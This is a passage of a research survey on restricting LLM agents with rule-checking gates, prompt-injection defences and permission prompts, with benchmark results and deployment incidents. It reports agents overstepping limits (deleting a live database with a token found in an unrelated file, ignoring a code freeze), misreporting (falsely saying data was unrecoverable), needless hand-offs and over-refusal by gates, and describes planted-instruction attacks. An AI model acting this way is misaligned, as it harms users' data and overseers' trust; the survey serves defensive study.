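Agent developers could copy both practices. Someone who knows the airline's policy could easily compare ten rules with their source sentences, but that would not reveal missing rules. The compiler took rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. The reviewer should therefore also go through the policy and look for a rule that enforces each clause.

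### Checking the gate's own code

Auditing the rules is not enough, because the software that enforces them can have a bug. In one retail conversation, Yu and colleagues' gate allowed a change to an order, but when they replayed the conversation, the same rules blocked it. This was one call among 582, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

The checking software can also be wrong. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) encodes SafeCap's definitions and rules of inference in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This guards against mistakes in the method, but not against every bug in the software that applies it.

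Proving that software is correct can take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. A language model could do some of this work without anyone having to trust it, because a computer can check the finished proof.

A gate that only compares tool calls with a short list of rules can also be a much smaller program than seL4, so proving that it enforces those rules correctly should take far less effort. A gate proven correct in this way would still refuse a permitted seat upgrade, because the airline's rule requires it to.

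## Controlled experiments: safety and task success when agents are restricted

A gate that refuses a permitted seat upgrade loses the airline some business. Researchers measure how much work a restriction prevents overall by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the restriction. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in simulated shops, airlines and offices. A program checks whether the agent reached the right result. In tests of prompt injection, researchers also count how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

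Some tested systems finalize or check a whole plan before the agent acts, while others judge each tool call as the agent proposes it. One system, Soteria, does both, so its results help separate the effect of planning from the effect of blocking.

### Checking a plan before anything runs

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who writes "Cancel reservation RES123". Before cancelling, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights. In the paper's simplified version of the policy, the agent may then cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours.

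Soteria's specifications express such rules as conditions on the record of tool calls. The first rule requires that, before any call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none. Other rules track data from one call to the next. For instance, a refund must use an amount derived from an earlier lookup of that reservation, so the agent can't invent a figure. Each tool also has a contract stating what must be true of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. A language model drafts the rules and contracts, and people check them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark.

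A model then writes a plan for the customer's request, made up of states and the transitions between them. Each transition includes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent can take the transition. The paper includes the following faulty plan.

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, end without cancelling.
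4. Cancel the reservation and end.

The plan omits the check for flown flights. An automated verifier finds this by following every path through the plan with a simulated log of tool calls. On the path through step 4, the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check for flown flights, which breaks the rule. Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs and returns the broken rule to the model, which can retry up to eight times.

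The verifier also checks that each call meets its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. The two guards at step 3 cover every possible number of hours. If they had been "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have left the agent with no permitted next step. Checking that the plan can't get stuck serves the same purpose as the non-blocking condition in supervisory control.

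Plans for common procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, can be verified once and reused as sub-plans. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

While the agent works, Soteria shows it the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out. By default, the agent may depart from the plan, for example to look up another reservation the customer also asks about. A strict mode blocks every call outside the plan.

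In the default mode, safety depends on a monitor that blocks a proposed call if adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. The agent receives the reason for the block, and the flowchart shows what it could do instead. If a plan fails verification after all the retries, the agent uses it anyway, with warnings attached, because the monitor still enforces the rules.

### Results on 207 tasks

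He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer and more open-ended computer work. They ran each task with four models. Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, while the best result for any other system was 93%.

The table separates all completed tasks from those completed without breaking a rule. With Soteria the two figures are the same.

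| Model | Tasks | Completed, unrestricted | Completed without a violation, unrestricted | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| | Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| | Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| | Retail | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| | Toolathlon | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
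| GPT-5.4-mini | Airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| | Retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Airline | 52.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| | Retail | 37.7% | 34.2% | 45.6% |
| | Toolathlon | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |

All four models completed more airline and retail tasks with the restriction than without it, even under the benchmarks' own scoring, which does not take Soteria's rules into account. This is the strongest evidence so far that restricting an agent can make it more capable.

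The retail results suggest that the unrestricted agent was too cautious and that a plan helped by specifying when to act. Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change to the shop's records in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it passed 23 customers to a human. One of them wanted to exchange an item from a delivered order. The agent made 11 calls to identify the customer, the order and the products, and then handed the case to a human. With a plan that named the exchange as the next step, the same model completed the exchange in 11 calls.

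On Toolathlon, the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed fell from 13 to 8, but the number it completed without a violation rose from 5 to 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rules. Some are precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it and reading every file back afterwards. A file the agent never read back may still be correct, so a user who only wants the file could reasonably prefer 13 completed tasks. An airline has much better reason to count a cancellation its rules forbid as a failure.

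### Planning, blocking and their price

To find out which part of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added its components one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below comes from their main comparison. Each pair of figures gives the share of tasks completed and the share completed without a violation.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan and no monitor | 48%, 34% | 52%, 28% |
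| Unverified plan | 54%, 44% | 58%, 32% |
| Verified plan | 56%, 46% | 56%, 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 54%, 50% | 62%, 38% |
| The same with the monitor | 60%, 60% | 62%, 62% |

Having a plan helped both models, but verifying it added at most one successful task out of 50. The monitor made the largest difference for Gemini 3 Flash, where violation-free success rose by 12 tasks, and it didn't reduce the number of tasks either model completed.

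The experiment did not test a monitor without a plan. The closest substitute is AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based gate (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which He and colleagues ran with a translation of their own rules. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, AgentSpec reached 50% violation-free success and Soteria 60%, based on a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison five times, with three planning retries instead of eight, the averages were 48.0% and 50.8%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. For this model, blocking may account for most of the benefit. The gap was much wider with Claude Opus 4.6, at 56% for AgentSpec and 88% for Soteria, so a strong model may be better at using a plan.

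Planning costs money because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The cost per acceptable result is the average cost of a task divided by the share of tasks completed without a violation.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Per task, unrestricted | Per task, Soteria | Per acceptable result, unrestricted | Per acceptable result, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
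| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.38 | $2.32 |

Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and He and colleagues say this plan reduces wasted steps. The conversational tasks became up to seven times as expensive for the smaller models.

### What full conformance means

He and colleagues measured conformance against the same rules that the monitor enforces. A working monitor will therefore score 100% with any model, and the score confirms only that the monitor works. The researchers also corrected incorrect rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company should do the same, but the final rules then fit these 207 tasks better than rules written in advance would have.

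In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unrestricted agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark gave the agent full marks, although He et al. call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

Soteria's monitor would have blocked those cancellations until the agent had checked for flown flights. But the eligibility rule, as listed, accepts any earlier lookup that showed a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked the flights and then cancelled would satisfy both cancellation rules and count towards the 100%.

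Another limitation is that all four models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, and He and colleagues set them to low reasoning effort where that setting existed. Newer models may complete so many of these tasks unaided that a plan would help little. The experiment shows no sign of this, since the strongest model gained most. On retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Soteria, compared with 8 for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

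The choice of tasks also favours restriction. Unlike much office work, the airline and retail benchmarks come with written policies that describe each procedure, so a sub-plan can follow the policy almost line by line.

### Writing the program before reading the data

An agent that can depart from its plan can also be persuaded to do so, and the monitor stops only departures that break a rule. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, requires the agent to follow its plan. It uses two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

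Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting starts at three. The program has three lines: read the chat, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. An instruction planted in the chat to forward all the messages elsewhere has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that wrote it never reads the chat.

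The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a rule can block messages to an address from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the attack, but it would also block the same request when no text has been planted, since Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

CaMeL applies these rules when the program reaches each call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, similar to Soteria's. In their example, an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program omits the approval step, CaMeL alone detects the omission only after the agent has analysed the security alert, which may take a long time. The earlier check finds it at once and returns a description of the faulty path, so the model can repair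 the program. The check treats a loop as able to run any number of times. This keeps the check finite but may cause it to reject some safe programs.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, adapted CaMeL and ran it on AgentDojo, the public test of prompt injection. Agents completed 18% to 31% of ordinary tasks with the adaptation and 65% to 88% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a newer test in which agents often have to take their next target from what they read, agents using the adaptation completed no tasks. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and their adaptation may have worked worse than the original. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the reduction on AgentDojo as comparatively modest.

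A score near zero on AgentDyn is still plausible. If a user writes "do what Alice's email asks", a program written before anyone opens the email can't contain the right steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of the design.

Foerster and colleagues tried to reduce the problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in any one run. Even with such long plans, the restricted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted ones. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

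An attacker can also exploit a harmless branch of a plan. Nearly every plan for using a website includes "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent then clicks through to a malicious site while still following the plan. A rule can't check this click the way it can check the recipient of an email, because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

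### When one restricted agent instructs another

Restricting each agent separately isn't enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL without additional data rules. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator gave both instructions. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack.

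The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both handled it as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request from the coordinator as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as genuine and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

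The proposed remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that data is still treated as untrusted when it passes to another agent. Across a new set of multi-agent tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The difference between 0.2% and zero is small on average, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. The separate channels reduced task success, though less for more capable models.

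### Judging each call

A gate that checks calls one at a time leaves the agent free to change its plan as it learns more. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. The gate blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message that explains the refusal and suggests trying something else, so the agent can carry on with the task.

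A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list contains a request to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read emails and post Slack messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting permission to messages sent to that name.

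Before a change takes effect, a solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If so, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise it applies automatically. An attacker who fools the rule-writing model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task success stayed about the same. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones.

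These results came from a setting that approved every change automatically, which Shi and colleagues used to represent a careless user. The guarantee about widening permissions doesn't apply in that setting, so the low attack rate depended on the rule-writing model resisting the planted text. Keeping the first set of rules throughout gave an attack rate of 2.5% on AgentDojo. Having a person review each request for more permission gave a rate of 0%, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or a malicious address, and real users may be less careful.

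ActGov, the gate that Zhang and colleagues propose, fixes its rules before the agent starts work. It describes each proposed call by a set of facts, each with a limited number of possible values, such as whether an email address came from the user or from a web page. One layer of rules limits the agent to the tools its task needs. Another prohibits certain actions in every task, and a third allows certain actions only after a condition is met, such as the user's approval.

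Before the agent starts work, a solver searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would allow something that a stated safety requirement forbids. The search can cover every combination because the number of combinations is finite. While the agent is working, software determines some of the facts directly, but a language model supplies those that require reading text, and it can get them wrong.

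| Agent's model | Benchmark | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ActGov | Successful attacks, without and with ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AgentDojo | 87.8%, 75.5% | 6.1%, 0% |
| | AgentDyn | 76.7%, 60.0% | 8.6%, 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | AgentDojo | 85.7%, 71.4% | 6.9%, 0% |
| | AgentDyn | 66.7%, 66.7% | 4.6%, 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | AgentDojo | 85.7%, 73.5% | 3.1%, 0% |
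| | AgentDyn | 65.0%, 61.7% | 3.6%, 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 65.3%, 61.2% | 3.6%, 0% |
| | AgentDyn | 46.7%, 43.3% | 11.1%, 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the low attack rates, but few of these attacks succeeded even without a defence. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AgentDojo, the gate prevented about 6 successful attacks in every 100 attempts, but the agent completed about 12 fewer of every 100 ordinary tasks. If one task in 100 contained an attack, about 200 ordinary tasks would fail because of the gate for each successful attack it prevented. That could be worthwhile for an agent that transfers money, but probably not for one that arranges meetings.

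This calculation assumes that attackers keep using the same attacks. If they find attacks that work better on the model, the case for a gate becomes stronger, because the gate's rules don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The AgentDyn results may also be too favourable. Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on half of the task-attack pairs and tested them on the other half. But the scores are consistent with a test on all 60 ordinary tasks, so the test probably included some tasks used to develop the rules.

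They also tested Progent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, more than with ActGov, but only 21.7% on AgentDyn. This gap suggests that Progent's good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to less predictable work, although, as with CaMeL, the figures come from a rival group.

### Doing something safe instead of refusing

Refusing an action is safe only if the agent can safely stop where it is. AgentSpec, the gate that He and colleagues used for comparison, can also respond with an action that the rule's author chose in advance. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger may be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent or have the model reconsider.

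Wang and colleagues tested the stopping response on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of instructions that would break or drop something and 29% of those that would create a fire hazard. With them, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The robot's success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

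The driving experiments show why a substitute action is sometimes necessary. In one scenario, a self-driving car stopped in the fast lane behind an obstacle and stayed there. In another, it got stuck behind a stationary vehicle. A rule that could only refuse actions would not have helped in either case, because the car had already stopped. With rules that changed how it drove, the car completed all eight scenarios without breaking the law.

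Railways already use this kind of response when automatic train protection applies the brakes. Braking is nearly always safe for a train, so the system's designers need only one substitute action. An agent may need a different one for each task. If a transfer fails halfway, for instance, the gate could return the money to the first account. If a rule requires a file to be read back after the agent writes it, the gate could read it back itself, but a gate that can only refuse calls can't enforce that rule.

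A gate that replaces an agent's action with its own can also cause harm. An interlocking never orders a train to move, so a mistake in its rules can't start a movement that nobody requested. Wang and colleagues tested driving rules written by a language model. For a vehicle ahead, their own rule adjusted the distances the car kept when following, yielding and overtaking. The model's rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which could cause a rear-end collision. The model's rules prevented lawbreaking in only five of the eight scenarios. Substitute actions therefore need at least as much checking as the agent's own.

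### When restriction raises capability and when it lowers it

Restriction raised capability most clearly on the retail tasks. Each request had a known procedure, which the unrestricted agent often failed to complete. An agent whose call was blocked could find a permitted next step in the plan. Steps were also faster with Soteria's monitor, taking a median of about one second compared with 2.5 seconds without it, because early refusals kept the agent from spending longer trying to recover from mistakes.

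Restriction lowered capability when the right next step depended on what the agent found along the way. This probably explains CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn, and it may explain some of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 lost on Toolathlon. A gate that checks only the current call may also allow a series of steps that leads to a dead end. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the rules can refer only to the results of past calls. Checking a plan in advance can reveal the dead end if the planner can predict the steps.

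Task completion fell most when the rules had been written for different work. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, agents completed 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 77% with no gate. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, agents completed 22%, compared with 76% under AgentDojo's own rules and 88% with no gate. No attack succeeded in either case, because the gate refused most actions it had no suitable rule for. A company that gives its agent a new kind of task without revising the rules is likely to see many false refusals.

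The quality of the rules also affected task completion far more than it affected security. Zhang and colleagues had three models write rules for AgentDyn without human review. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under each set of rules, but the same agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks with one set, 32% with another and 28% with the third.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models will lose less performance when restricted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lost less under their restriction, and the strongest model gained most from Soteria. But in Foerster and colleagues' tests of computer use, smaller models gained while the best ones lost at least 43% of their performance. A stronger model can benefit more from a good plan, but it can also lose more when it can't react to what is on the screen.

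A restricted agent may also need less supervision, a benefit that benchmarks don't measure if they count only completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents that had to ask a person before risky actions. Agents that tracked where their data came from needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an ordinary agent and completed the same share of tasks. An agent that planned its work to avoid breaking rules did better still than one that waited for the gate to block it. For someone who would otherwise have to approve each step, a restriction could save time overall, even if the agent completes no more tasks.

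## Deployed agents: how widely people set permissions, and what followed

An agent that asks for approval less often saves its user time, but the remaining requests protect the user only if someone reads them. Most of the evidence on whether people read them comes from programmers. Their agents can usually use a command shell, so one careless approval can permit almost anything.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

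Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rejected nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

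The survey asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Altogether, 64% often approved at least one type this way.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

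A developer can reread code after the agent has written it, but to approve a command, they have to predict its effects in the middle of other work. Rereading the code may not reveal those effects, since a command can delete a database without changing the program. Developers who read diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without reviewing them. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs give developers something concrete to check.

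The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. About half restricted what the agent could access, and only 20% logged or audited its actions. Nobody can count careless approvals without a log, and nobody counted signalmen's routine uses of the release key either.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't establish why, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people read prompts.

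Approving an action without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar or harmless, so the 61% figure doesn't measure mistakes. The survey also didn't ask about standing permissions. A developer who had approved everything in advance would see few prompts, and so might report few careless approvals.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. But about 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights over the whole machine.

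A gate could enforce limits like these without anyone having to stay alert, but users may not write good rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the participants blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them when they were busiest, and they approved most of the overreach themselves.

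### What companies' own records show

Companies can observe what users do instead of asking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but the comparison is weak because a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous.

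Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was being studied. During the task, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model judges the agent's actions in place of the user.

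| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having a tired human check the commands auto mode let through would have added very little.

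This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no files or customers of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and both people and models might do worse with subtle ones.

The results are also consistent with the prediction that many false alarms teach users to override the true ones. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

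Auto mode relies on a model's judgement rather than fixed rules. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably worse than manual approval for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

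Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and another model graded the harm. The comparison also excluded unflagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary sessions under either mode.

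### Reducing the number of prompts

A sandbox can replace many approvals with a fixed boundary. If a command can touch only one folder and has no network connection, the user has less reason to inspect it. Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, cites the company's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut prompts by 84%.

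A correctly configured sandbox removes those prompts without giving the agent more access. But a sandbox can also block legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or building a program. Some products respond by offering to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

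A standing permission also removes prompts, but it does so by widening what the agent may do without asking. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to replace a word in one file. The user could choose never to be asked again about the command that makes such edits, which would permit much more than that one edit.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. It doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all users or only of those with standing permissions. Permission to run any Python program is nearly as broad as permission to run any command, because a Python program, like a shell, can take actions that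 a short list of approved actions is meant to exclude.

Other users turn the prompts off entirely. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and 62% of users had at some time either turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### Do permissions widen, or do people just differ?

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained 2%. Much of the rest may come from individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some kinds of work than in others. If a company lets each employee set permissions, some settings will probably be strict and others loose, with little relation to how dangerous the work is.

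Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards. They also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval prompts may offer the least protection when agents have the most autonomy.

About a third of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, while 22% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. A survey taken once can't track whether a person becomes more permissive, so the first figure relies on respondents' recollections. It may be too low, because people don't like to admit carelessness.

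Anthropic's usage records show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, reports that experienced users increasingly let Claude run without manual approval. The company suggests growing trust as one explanation, but notes that Claude Code initially asks for approval of every action, so some users may simply be changing a default they never liked. People still using the product after several months may also have been comfortable with autonomy from the start.

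Anthropic says the share of users with a standing permission was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. New users should lower that share, because they have had little time to write such rules, so existing users seem to be widening their permissions. A rule written to avoid one interruption stays in force until someone removes it, and users have little reason to look for old rules that cause them no trouble.

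Wider permission doesn't always mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Watching the output may be a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it can't stop a single request that destroys data before anyone has read the request.

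### The PocketOS deletion

That happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its hosting company, Railway, has nothing to do with trains.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used an API token (a string of characters that gives one program access to another) that it had found in an unrelated file.

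In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the company had created the token only to manage its web addresses. But the token was valid for the whole account. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and one request deleted the database and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) also reports, but nothing enforced these instructions. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that requests sent directly by software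 took effect at once. The delay therefore protected only the route that people normally used, much as the signalling near Wollaston did not cover the siding's points.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway had a clear example of this weakness causing harm without an AI agent. On 13 April, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard.

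Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says customers couldn't limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower types existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be partly right, because a token confined to one project might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

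The incident partly fits the prediction that gates become unsafe when people change tools, credentials or rules. Someone had created a credential for one job and left it where an agent could find it during another. But Railway's API had always carried out deletions immediately, so the more serious weakness was in the original design.

The agent later wrote a text admitting that it had guessed and broken its rules. News reports featured this text prominently, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an action without a reliable record of what produced it. The token's permissions and the missing delay are much better established. This agent is also not the only one to have used credentials it was not given for the task. Some models in tests have used credentials or files from outside their sandbox, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

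PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Anyone counting permanent losses from such summaries would wrongly include this incident.

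### Missing restrictions and overridden ones

A similar failure occurred in July 2025 at Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for users. The agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent could still change it. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it.

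Zhong and colleagues describe a case that resembles a signalman turning a release key. A user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The previous two cases differ because no lock blocked the agent.

| Case | Stated protection | What the software enforced | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Instructions against destructive commands | No delay or confirmation for deletions requested by software | Missing restriction |
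| Replit, 2025 | A declared code freeze | Nothing that kept the agent away from live data | Missing restriction |
| Cursor user | Delete protection | A block on deletion, until the user turned it off | Overridden restriction |

The two cases need different remedies. Better prompts or stricter rules about overrides would not have helped Replit's customer, who had no lock to override. The Cursor user needed a narrower override, such as one that let the agent delete only the listed duplicates and expired when the job was done.

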